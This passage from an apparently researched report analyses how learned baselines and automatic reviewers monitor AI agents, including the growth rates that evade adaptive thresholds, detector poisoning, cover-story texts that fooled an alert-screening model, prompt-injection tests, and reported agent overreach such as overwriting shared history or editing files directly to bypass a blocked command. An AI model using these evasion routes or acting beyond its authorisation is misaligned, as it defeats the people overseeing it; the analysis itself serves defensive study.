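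Records of why behaviour changed can help explain a sudden shift. Sharif's proposed standard for AI agents requires a signed record whenever someone changes an agent's code, the software it depends on or its underlying model, so a sudden shift without a record stands out. For a human user, the equivalent might be a note that the person has changed jobs. These records are less helpful for a gradual increase, which has no start date to match them to.

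### How much growth an adaptive threshold misses

Suppose a system alerts when today's count exceeds *c* times the baseline *m*, an exponentially weighted average of past days that gives the newest day a weight of λ. If today's count is *r* times the baseline, the next baseline is

*m*_new = (1 − λ)*m* + λ*rm* = [1 + λ(*r* − 1)] · *m*

If the count stays at *r* times the baseline, both grow by the factor in square brackets every day. The system alerts only when *r* is greater than *c*, so the fastest steady growth that never triggers an alert is

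*g* = 1 + λ(*c* − 1)

If a user's count starts level with the baseline, it is *g* times the baseline on the first day of growth. The ratio of count to baseline then climbs towards 1 + (*g* − 1)/λ without overshooting it, so growth at or below the limit never triggers an alert.

With λ = 0.05 and *c* = 2, the limit is 5% a day. An assistant that starts at 20 messages a day could be sending 86 after 30 days and about 1,600 after 90. One that starts at ten deletions a day would pass 400 on day 76 and could then delete all 400 files without a prompt.

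| Weight of newest day (λ) | Alert multiple (*c*) | Fastest unnoticed daily growth | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 2 | 2.3% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 2-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.05 | 2 | 5% | 4.3-fold | 81-fold |
| 0.1 | 2 | 10% | 17-fold | about 5,300-fold |

Doubling λ gives people in new jobs fewer needless prompts, but it also doubles the daily growth that the system will miss.

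Real counts vary, so growth right at the limit would trigger alerts on the busier days. With slower growth of 2% a day, the count settles at 1.4 times the baseline, and a day has to be 43% above the trend to trigger an alert. That would be rare for a user whose counts vary by about 15% from day to day, yet the volume still grows sixfold in 90 days. An attacker who controls an automated agent can also keep its activity perfectly smooth.

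Measuring departures in standard deviations does not remove the problem, because growth also inflates the standard deviation. For the user who averages 20 messages a day with a standard deviation of 10, if both figures update with λ = 0.05, smooth growth of 15% a day never produces a z-score of 3, even though it multiplies the volume by 66 in a month.

### Adding a ceiling or a slower baseline

A fixed ceiling catches growth, however slow, if it lasts long enough. With a ceiling of 100 messages, the assistant whose volume grows by 5% a day triggers an alert on day 33.

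A second, slower baseline can detect this growth sooner. Sharif includes a 90-day window, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.022, specifically as a defence against baseline poisoning. If the system also alerts when the count exceeds twice this slower average, the same growth triggers an alert on day 18, at 48 messages.

However, the slower baseline still misses growth of up to 2.2% a day, which compounds to a sevenfold increase in 90 days. Any baseline that keeps updating from everything it receives will miss growth that is slow enough. Only a fixed reference point, such as a ceiling or an early baseline that someone has checked, closes this gap completely.

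### Three feedback loops

In the growth calculation, the system treats every day without an alert as normal, even though no one has examined those days. It therefore counts its own lack of an alert as evidence that the activity was harmless, which makes it less likely to alert the next day.

A second loop arises because the system receives a person's verdict only on the actions it escalates. This is a case of the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of an employer, who learns how well candidates perform only after hiring them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation.

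Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the system escalates 200, including four of the harmful ones. If the reviewer judges all 200 correctly, the records will show only four harmful actions. The system missed six of the ten, a miss rate of 60%, but anyone who treats the unexamined actions as harmless will calculate a miss rate of zero. A model trained on the records under the same assumption would learn from six harmful actions labelled as safe.

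Leaving out the unexamined actions does not solve this, because the escalated ones are not a representative sample. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about predicting patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose outcomes doctors observe. Testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a biased estimate of its performance.

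*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) measured how missing outcomes affect training, using simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker follows up the call. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could compare each model's predictions with the outcomes of all cases. Every method that learned from outcomes performed worse when trained only on the followed-up cases. A model that predicted the workers' decisions instead was unaffected, since every call had a recorded decision, but it would copy the workers' mistakes.

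Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of cases it under-represents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail when earlier decisions determine which cases get verdicts, even if the data include everything that influenced those decisions. For example, a system that never escalates small file transfers has no verdicts on them to give extra weight to.

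Wei cites predictive policing as a case where selective labels can produce a runaway loop. Police discover crimes where they patrol, the records show more crime in those places, and the software sends more patrols there. The proposed correction, importance sampling, weights each discovery by the inverse of the chance that police would have been there to make it. An agent's supervisors could do the same if the system escalated a random 1% of the actions it would normally let through, and each harmful action found this way would count as about a hundred.

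In the third loop, the system learns from the user's approvals, which it may treat as consent even when the user did not read the prompt. Suppose people approve all harmless actions and 86% of harmful ones, the share of Anthropic's testers who let the planted command through. An approval then raises the odds that an action was harmless by a factor of only 1/0.86, or about 1.2. Ten independent approvals would raise the odds roughly fourfold, but ten quick clicks from one tired person are closer to a single judgement. A refusal is much stronger evidence that an action was harmful, because few people refuse harmless requests by reflex.

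Each of these loops also makes its own effects hard to detect. As the baseline rises, the user gets fewer prompts and so has fewer chances to object. The records then show fewer objections even though the system's judgement is getting worse.

### A real case: bust-out fraud

Credit-card fraudsters exploit a system that extends more trust to accounts with good records. In a bust-out, someone builds up a good credit record, borrows as much as possible and disappears without repaying. The account often belongs to a synthetic identity, a fictitious person assembled from invented and sometimes real details. According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), fraudsters may maintain such accounts for months or years. They make small purchases and pay them off, and lenders raise their credit limits in response. *A Case Involving Synthetic Identity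 Fraud, Credit Card Bust-Out Scheme*, from the credit union association NAFCU, adds that card use also rises during this period, so the account's history includes heavier spending.

*Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring* (Bobkoff, 2013) reported that 18 people had allegedly used 7,000 invented identities to open 25,000 credit cards over at least six years. They first made payments responsibly to improve the identities' credit scores. *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2018) says that the group also gave credit bureaus false information. The office put the confirmed losses at more than $200 million and announced the sentencing of the last of 22 defendants in January 2018.

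Like a learned baseline, a credit limit gives an account more freedom based on its past behaviour, though lenders raise limits deliberately, partly because they want customers to borrow more, whereas an adaptive baseline rises automatically. An account holder who plans a bust-out can easily produce good behaviour. The Federal Reserve cites an average loss of $15,000 per synthetic identity in 2016.

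Accounts opened with synthetic identities are hard to detect beforehand because most behave normally at any given time. The Federal Reserve infers this from an industry estimate that lenders write off less than 30% of the accounts that probably belong to synthetic identities. Another industry study found that models built for traditional identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of potentially synthetic applicants.

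Lenders also often record losses from synthetic customers as ordinary credit losses, because a synthetic customer who stops paying looks like a real person who has run out of money. A fraud model trained on those records would learn that the accounts were not fraudulent. The lender also misses the chance to look for linked accounts, and the fraudster may be able to reuse the identity once the bad debt drops off its credit report after seven years.

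### How far an attacker can move a baseline

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how far an attacker can shift a detector that keeps learning. Their detector represents each event as a point and accepts the event if its point lies within a fixed radius of the average of past points. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful event that currently lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker can add events but cannot alter anyone else's, and knows how the detector works and its current state. They measure the shift in multiples of the radius.

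| Situation | Largest shift, in radii | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The detector remembers everything | ln(1 + *i*/*n*) after *i* added events | It starts with *n* events, and all new ones come from the attacker |
| The detector has a fixed memory of *n* events | *i*/*n* | All new events come from the attacker |
| Fixed memory, and the attacker supplies a share ν of new events | ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts | Ordinary events stay centred on the original average, and the detector accepts all of them |
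| As above, but learning stops if the false positive rate exceeds α | [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)] on average | Ordinary behaviour is stable and symmetrical, and the defender can measure the false positive rate reliably |

The first two results show that discarding old events makes a detector easier to manipulate. To shift a detector with 1,000 initial events by three radii, an attacker needs about 19,000 events if the detector keeps every event, and 3,000 if its memory has a fixed size. But a detector that keeps every event also becomes steadily slower to follow legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise.

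The fixed-memory result applies to a detector that updates its average with a constant weight of 1/*n*, which is an exponentially weighted average with λ = 1/*n*. The shift grows linearly because the radius is constant. In the earlier growth calculation, the alert threshold was a multiple of the baseline, so the margin widened as the baseline rose and the growth compounded. A fixed margin would slow the growth. If the system with λ = 0.05 alerted at 20 messages above the baseline instead of at twice the baseline, smooth growth could raise the baseline by at most one message a day, from 20 to 110 in 90 days. But a margin wide enough for a busy user would be too loose for a quiet one.

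The third result is more encouraging because ordinary events pull the average back towards its original position. The pull gets stronger as the average moves away, until it balances the attacker's push. An attacker who supplies 5% of events can shift the average by only 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% can shift it by 0.25.

This protection disappears when the attacker supplies nearly all the events, as is usual when a baseline covers a single user. If an attacker takes over the office assistant, every new action in its baseline may be the attacker's. In a baseline shared by 100 similar users, the attacker would supply about 1% of the actions, but a surge from one account would be much harder to detect. A system could avoid this trade-off by comparing each user with both their own history and a group baseline.

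Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack. An attacker with full control of new data had to replace at most 35% of the initial training data to make the detector accept the attack. An attacker with limited control would have needed about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the theoretical threshold was 15.2% of the traffic, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

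In the fourth situation, a large shift would push ordinary events outside the radius and cause false alarms. The system responds by restoring an earlier, safe version of the baseline and temporarily switching off learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the false positive rate. But legitimate change also causes false alarms. A worker's new job could stop the system from learning just when the baseline needs to change, and someone would have to review the alerts and turn learning back on.

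### Robust statistics and its limits

Another approach is to make the baseline less sensitive to extreme data. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on a detector that learns the main patterns in a network's traffic by principal component analysis, a method that summarises many related measurements with a few combined ones. The attacker adds traffic to one route before the real attack so that large swings there look normal. In the group's earlier study, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), adding about 4% more traffic to the affected links raised the chance of evading detection from 4% to 8%. Using more components in the detector did not help.

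Gradual poisoning was more effective. *Antidote* simulated a detector that retrained every week after discarding any traffic it had flagged. When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the chance of evasion rose from under 4% to 50% in three weeks. The detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, because each week's model had been trained on the traffic that the previous week's model missed. The simulation used artificial data without long-term drift because the real data were too unstable for a test over many weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that the failure is more telling because stable data should be the easy case.

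Their defence, also called Antidote, replaces averages and variances with statistics based on the median. Its strength depends on the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must control to move an estimate as far as they like. A single extreme enough value can move a mean that far, but an attacker must control about half the data to do the same to a median. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector and that, without poisoning, it performed almost as well as the original.

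A median offers much less protection against slow growth in one user's activity, because it ignores only a minority of strange days and steady growth changes every day. Suppose the baseline is the median of the last 39 days, a window comparable to λ = 0.05. If activity rises steadily, the median is the count from 20 days ago. The system alerts when today's count is more than twice that figure, so it misses growth of up to 3.5% a day. That is better than 5%, but it still allows 23-fold growth in 90 days.

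Later studies differ on how well detectors resist poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three attacks that got past a broad range of defences that filter out unusual training data, by adding only 3% poisoned data. Filtering works only when harmful data look unusual, so an attacker who knows the filter can choose data that look normal. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors that keep learning in industrial control systems were more robust than detectors in other fields. This may be because physical processes limit which combinations of sensor readings are possible. Few such limits apply to how many messages or files an office assistant can handle.

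### What the defences cost

Every defence against drift makes the system slower to accept change, so people whose work has legitimately changed get more alerts. The table compares several defences for a user who starts at 20 messages a day. The basic system has λ = 0.05 and alerts at twice the baseline. The middle column gives the day when growth of 5% a day first triggers an alert. The last column counts the needless alerts after a legitimate, permanent rise to 60 messages a day, if the system sends at most one alert a day and keeps learning from flagged days.

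| System | First alert under 5% daily growth | Needless alerts after a rise to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | Never | 6 |
| With a fixed cap of 50 messages | Day 19 | One every day |
| With a second, 90-day baseline | Day 18 | 13 |
| With the baseline's rise capped at 1% a day | Day 18 | 41 |
| With a reset to the original baseline every 30 days | Day 31 | 6, and 6 more after each reset |
| With an alert at twice the average of colleagues, who stay at 20 | Day 15 | One every day |

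**Hard caps** are simple, and an attacker cannot move them by changing the account's behaviour. But a legitimate user who outgrows a cap will trigger alerts until someone raises it. If supervisors raise caps whenever people complain, the caps become adaptive thresholds, although they still move only when a person decides to change them. Caps are therefore better suited to actions that should stay rare in any job, such as permanent deletions, than to messages.

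**Capped learning rates** limit the damage but don't prevent it. A baseline that can rise by only 1% a day can still rise about 2.4-fold in 90 days. The cap also slows adjustment to legitimate changes, so the worker in a new job gets 41 alerts instead of six, which is more than enough to form a habit of dismissing them.

**Learning only from reviewed data** breaks the loop in which silence counts as approval. If no one reviews ordinary days, the baseline stays at 20 and the growing account triggers an alert on day 15. But if reviewers see only flagged days, the baseline learns only from unusually busy ones. Suppose a user averages 20 messages a day, but the days that reviewers see and confirm as legitimate average 55. The baseline will then move towards 55, even though the user's habits have not changed. To prevent this, reviewers also have to examine some ordinary days, which uses part of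 the alert budget. They also have to read what they approve, or the system will learn from approvals given out of habit.

Peer comparison works well for a busy season because everyone's activity rises together. It works less well when only one person's job has changed, and it misses drift that affects the whole group, such as when a software update makes every assistant delete more files. The Federal Reserve recommends looking for links between accounts, such as a shared address or Social Security number, but warns against relying on a single characteristic. A short credit history may point to a synthetic identity, but it is also common among immigrants and people who have recently left prison.

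The effect of **periodic resets** depends on which baseline the system uses afterwards. Returning to an old baseline that someone has checked exposes gradual growth, but also brings back alerts about every legitimate change since then. If the system discards its baseline and learns a new one from recent activity, it produces few alerts and treats all the accumulated drift as normal. A reviewer could approve a new reference baseline at each reset, which would replace many small decisions with one larger one.

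**Random audits** are the only one of these defences that can show how much harm the system is missing, whatever form the harm takes. The number of audits needed depends on how common the harm is. If 5% of the actions that pass without a prompt are wrong, auditing 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong action. In the earlier example, only six of the 9,800 unexamined actions were harmful, so the same chance would require about 3,850 audits. Random audits are therefore good at catching drift that has spread through much of an agent's work, but they would probably miss a single theft.

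Random audits also work against attackers who know about them, because even someone who knows the sampling rate cannot tell which actions will be checked. Sharif recommends keeping detection thresholds secret and making them partly random. Kloft and Laskov are more cautious and argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since anyone who can observe the same activity can estimate what the detector has learned. Random selection meets this stricter standard. But most audited actions will be harmless, so sending the audits to the agent's user as extra approval prompts would add to the fatigue that the baseline was meant to reduce.

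## Tests of learned baselines and predicted permissions on recorded and simulated data

Hospital monitors suit tests on recorded data because they record continuously, and the patient's notes usually show later whether something was wrong.

### Personal limits on hospital monitors

Van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, used records from 39 patients recovering from surgery in Amsterdam. Each patient wore a chest patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. An alarm sounded when seven readings in a row fell outside a fixed range, such as 40 to 120 heartbeats a minute. About 4,000 hours of recording contained 83 alarms and 18 adverse events, such as pneumonia or a wound infection.

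The researchers then simulated other alarm rules on the same data. One was a personal baseline, which kept the fixed limits for the first 24 hours and then replaced them with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the patient's own readings from that day. Another triggered an alarm when readings rose or fell steeply over four hours, whatever their level.

| Alarm rule | Events with an alarm in the 24 hours before diagnosis | Events with an alarm at any time | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
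|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 39% | 61% | 0.49 | 59% |
| Personal limits from the first 24 hours | 56% | 78% | 1.81 | 83% |
| Steep change over four hours | 50% | 78% | 3.47 | 94% |
| Fixed limits, 12 readings in a row instead of 7 | 33% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Fixed limits, lower at night | 39% | 61% | 0.45 | 55% |
| Three changes to the fixed limits combined | 61% | 72% | 0.59 | 70% |

Personal limits gave early warning of ten events instead of seven, but they also produced about 220 more alarms, or 73 for each additional early warning. On a ward with 30 such patients, alarms would rise from 15 to 54 a day, and 45 of the 54 would be false.

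Even a stable patient can trigger many of these alarms. A day contains 720 readings, so about seven fall in the top 1%, just enough to sound the alarm if they come in a row. The first day of recording may also be unusual. A patient who spent it in bed could later set off alarms just by walking around. Van Rossum and colleagues question whether a patient's own readings after surgery are a sound basis for deciding what is normal.

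The combined rule in the last row raised the upper limits for the first four days after surgery, raised them again during the daytime, and waited longer before sounding. Its result is puzzling because each change makes an alarm harder to trigger, and each one alone detected fewer events than the original limits. The researchers could only suggest that the benefit of a change depends heavily on the rest of the algorithm. They also chose the settings using the same 39 patients they tested them on, and with only 18 events, a single event shifts the detection rate by more than five percentage points. The rule needs testing on new patients before a hospital relies on it.

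A much larger replay simulated alarms from the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen levels. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, used 962 intensive-care records from Boston. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. At the original setting, oxygen rose back above the limit within a minute in 71% of alarms, so the looser setting probably removed many alarms for brief dips and false readings caused by movement. But the study did not measure which alarms mattered, so it cannot show how many real emergencies the looser setting would have missed.

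The same records are good evidence for personal limits. One tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the alarm rate at the original setting and 67% at the looser one. However, a personal limit would soon be out of date. Even at the original setting, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms, and many patients who had a period of frequent alarms had few or none for most of their stay. A baseline would have to adapt within hours, which is risky. Lansdowne and colleagues point out that repeated alarms can come from a deteriorating patient whose oxygen hovers around the limit, and a baseline that followed this patient's readings down would silence the alarm.

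Individual limits can also move alarms from one group to another. *Triage specific patient monitoring greatly impacts the number of alarming events* (Bech, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applied two sets of limits to recordings from 884 emergency patients in Odense, Denmark: the monitors' standard limits, and limits based on how urgent staff had judged each patient to be on arrival. These "individual" limits were therefore really group limits. With them, alarms fell from 1,503 to 472 for the two most urgent groups but rose from 1,844 to 5,661 for patients classed as not urgent, and the total went up by 35%. The rise is probably because limits suited to a fairly healthy patient are narrow, so small changes cross them. A personal baseline for an office account with little activity would have the same problem.

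### A simulated company with an alert budget

A security team often has a single queue of alerts from the whole organisation, so a useful detector has to put real attacks near the top. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared detectors on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The standard version has 200 people and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. It contains 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Each detector learned from the first 12 hours, and Canale scored it on the rest.

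The main measure is recall within an alert budget. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector finds, or one minus the miss rate. To calculate it within a budget, Canale sorts a detector's alerts from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list until the false alerts reach ten a day. Only the attacks found by that point count.

| Detector | False alerts per day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alerts a day |
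|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known misuse | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Signals combined, mild discount for common ones | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Signals combined, strong discount for common ones | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk shared between linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The behaviour baselines covered people, devices, services and running programs. They flagged combinations never seen before and volumes far from the average. They found more than half of the attacks, but a team with time for only ten false alerts a day would have seen 7% of the attacks, because most were no more unusual than harmless events flagged the same day.

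Combining signals helped far more than any single baseline. Each account or device has a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. A new warning sign with weight *w* raises it to

*r*_new = 1 − (1 − *r*_old)(1 − *w*), where *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

Here *s* is the strength of the sign and *f* is how many times a day the rule behind it fires across the company. The risk halves every six hours, so old signs soon matter little. Suppose an account shows two signs of strength 0.8, such as a login from a new device and an unusually large download. If each rule fires twice a day, each sign has a weight of 0.67, and together they raise the risk from zero to 0.89, above the alert level of 0.7. If each rule fires 90 times a day, each weight is 0.08 and the risk reaches only 0.15.

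Discounting common signs accounts for much of the improvement. Within the budget, the formula above found 49% of attacks, while simply adding up the signals found 2%. Sharing risk between linked accounts and devices helped mainly with attacks that leave traces in several systems, raising recall on those attacks from 62% to 81% with the same signals and budget.

These gains largely depended on knowing the attacks in advance. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after tuning the rules. The best detector in the table found 97% of attacks of the earlier types but only 30% of those of the ten later types. This is a serious weakness, because the detector's behaviour baselines are supposed to catch misuse that nobody has anticipated.

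None of the detectors that worked within an alert budget caught data thefts that appeared only as large reads or copies in a single log. Canale then added a baseline for each user, database table and hour of the day, plus one for the size of data transfers, and the system found 29 of the 39 thefts with no extra false alerts. A baseline that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts disguised as routine copying between data centres. The new baselines may do less well elsewhere, since Canale designed them after seeing which thefts the detectors had missed.

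The detectors handled sudden changes in ordinary work well. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised the combined signals' false alerts from 30 to 35 a day. But most runs lasted two days or less, which was too short to test the slow growth that an adaptive baseline is worst at detecting. Company growth was a bigger problem. With ten times as many people and events, recall within the same budget fell from 62% to 32% for one of the combined detectors, because each attack competed with ten times as much harmless activity.

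Canale's measure also slightly overstates performance, because it sets the threshold at the point where false alerts reach ten a day, which requires knowing which alerts are false. A working team has to set its threshold beforehand. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies and applied them to seven others, the tuned combined detectors kept almost the same recall, but each exceeded ten false alerts a day in two to four of the seven.

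The simulation is favourable in other ways. Every system keeps complete logs, the records needed to link them are all present, and the simulated people behave more alike than real ones. There are also about 35 attacks a day. With 63% of them found and 11 false alerts a day, about two thirds of alerts would be real, counting one alert per attack. With one attack a month, about one alert in 500 would be real. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security staff had staged break-ins, the baselines flagged 32,000 first-time events a day. Canale's detectors found break-ins within the budget only once, with a single alert that covered 19 of the 169 cases.

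The normal behavior of an AI agent that repeats the same few tasks may be easier to learn than a person's. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from the order in which an agent uses its tools and the conditions under which it moves from one to the next. For example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments should look up the symptoms first, and should not send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The researchers tested it in two invented settings, healthcare and company purchasing, each with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. The detector scored 0.93 and 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alerts that are real.

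These scores would be much worse at a realistic base rate. If precision and recall were both 93% on that mix of runs, the detector would flag about 1.6% of normal runs. If only one run in 2,000 were abnormal, about 3% of its alerts would be correct. The abnormal runs also broke the same kinds of pattern that the detector checks, which makes them easier to find than harm that follows the usual steps. The method never discards a learned relationship, so any misuse in the training history would stay in the baseline.

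### Predicting what a user would allow

A system can also learn from a user's decisions instead of the volume of activity. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, participants chose whether the assistant could share particular pieces of information with a tool, with the options "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

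The researchers then predicted these answers in two ways. Collaborative filtering based its predictions on participants who had made similar choices. A language model predicted each user's next decision from their earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. The final system gave the language model the most reliable results from the collaborative filter as additional examples.

| Questions answered earlier by the same user | Accuracy | Refused data that the system would share | Allowed data that the system would withhold |
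|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Of the 7,563 answers in the test, 69.3% gave permission, so always predicting permission would have been slightly more accurate than predicting from the user's background alone. Adding the user's answers to the first one to four questions raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Each question covered several pieces of information and so involved several decisions, but this warm-up is still short compared with the weeks that a volume baseline needs.

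Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, also found that background information alone predicts people's privacy decisions poorly. They gave nine language models the demographics, experience and stated attitudes of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure is not comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Larger models and longer reasoning hardly improved the results, which suggests that the models were limited more by missing information about each person than by their ability.

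Wu and colleagues' highest accuracy, 94.4%, applies only to the system's most confident predictions, which covered 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, the system would therefore decide 26, get one or two of them wrong, and still ask the user about the other 74. The test also left out "ask me next time" answers. When the tools needed the information, about 45% of replies were firm answers and the rest were "ask me next time", so confident predictions might cover only about one request in nine in practice.

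Automating every decision would remove all the prompts but cause more errors. Per 100 requests, the system would share about five pieces of information that the user had refused to share, and withhold about ten that the user would have allowed. Suppose the user would have answered every prompt correctly, and a wrongly withheld item is as bad as one extra prompt. Automation is then worthwhile only if a wrongly shared item is less than about 19 times as bad as a prompt. That is plausible for someone's taste in music but not for a passport number.

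The system was also least accurate where mistakes matter most. It predicted every answer about hobbies correctly, but only 59% of those about payment details and 62% of those about personal identification numbers. Its errors in both categories were mostly refusals, which are safer than wrongly granting permission. People with inconsistent preferences were also hard to predict. Average accuracy was 70% for the fifth of users with the worst results and 98% for the fifth with the best.

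Even a perfect prediction would copy the user's own mistakes. A quarter of the permission questions included information the tool did not need. When participants wrongly believed such information was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues say that, except where they examine these mistakes, most of their analysis uses only information the tools needed. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the system predicts preferences about reasonable requests, and are weak evidence of whether it would stop an agent that asks for too much. The answers were also hypothetical, with no one's real data at stake.

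### A reviewer that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, compares each action with what the user asked for instead of learning the user's normal volume of activity. It therefore needs no warm-up period and has no personal baseline for an attacker to shift. It can also flag the first harmful action, while a volume limit triggers only once a count is unusual.

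The system sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier goes ahead without review and covers reading and searching files, along with anything allowed by the user's own narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also go ahead because developers can inspect them later in the project's version history. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project, and goes to the automatic reviewer.

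The reviewer is a fast filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Both stages receive the same information, but only the second reasons step by step. Together they block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of real overreach. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removes them so that text from the agent or a hostile web page cannot mislead the reviewer into a bad decision. Canale's experiments with language models that screen security alerts suggest that this danger is real. Within eight attempts, an attacker who could see a small model's verdicts and try again got it to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had previously passed on to analysts. The successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as a note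 that the operations team had authorised an urgent repair.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system asks the human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and it stops the agent if no one is available. Most false positives therefore make the agent try again without interrupting the user. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate. False blocks are probably not independent, because an agent that has just been blocked may try something similar. If they were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare.

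### Why auto mode mistakes earlier approvals for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which is one way to tidy the changes but goes well beyond the request. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as permission for the new one.

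This is hard to fix because the reviewer needs the user's messages to know what the user wants. Anthropic tried a version that saw only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Changing the reviewer's instructions did not help enough to justify the drawbacks either. The reviewer has to work out how far a permission extends, and people rarely spell that out. A system that learns from approvals faces the same difficulty, and its misreadings carry over into later sessions.

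The 17% miss rate comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that no one noticed, because Anthropic found the cases through employees who refused an action or through later checks that flagged it.

### Newer and independent tests

The first independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up files without saying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised.

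Part of the reason is that 37% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer does not check. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing files directly. But the reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these requests had almost no relation to whether the user had agreed. The test deliberately concentrated on hard cases, and Ji and colleagues do not think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. It does show that the 17% figure depends on most users' requests being clearer than those in the test.

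In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of the reviewer by Apollo Research, an AI safety company it had engaged to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a destination for code was public or private. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

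| Test of auto mode | Cases | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | 52 cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, artificial attacks | Not stated | 7% after changes | Not stated |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 160 actions that reached the reviewer | 70% | 32% |

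Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when those models ran without permission checks, so almost all the protection came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the reviewer.

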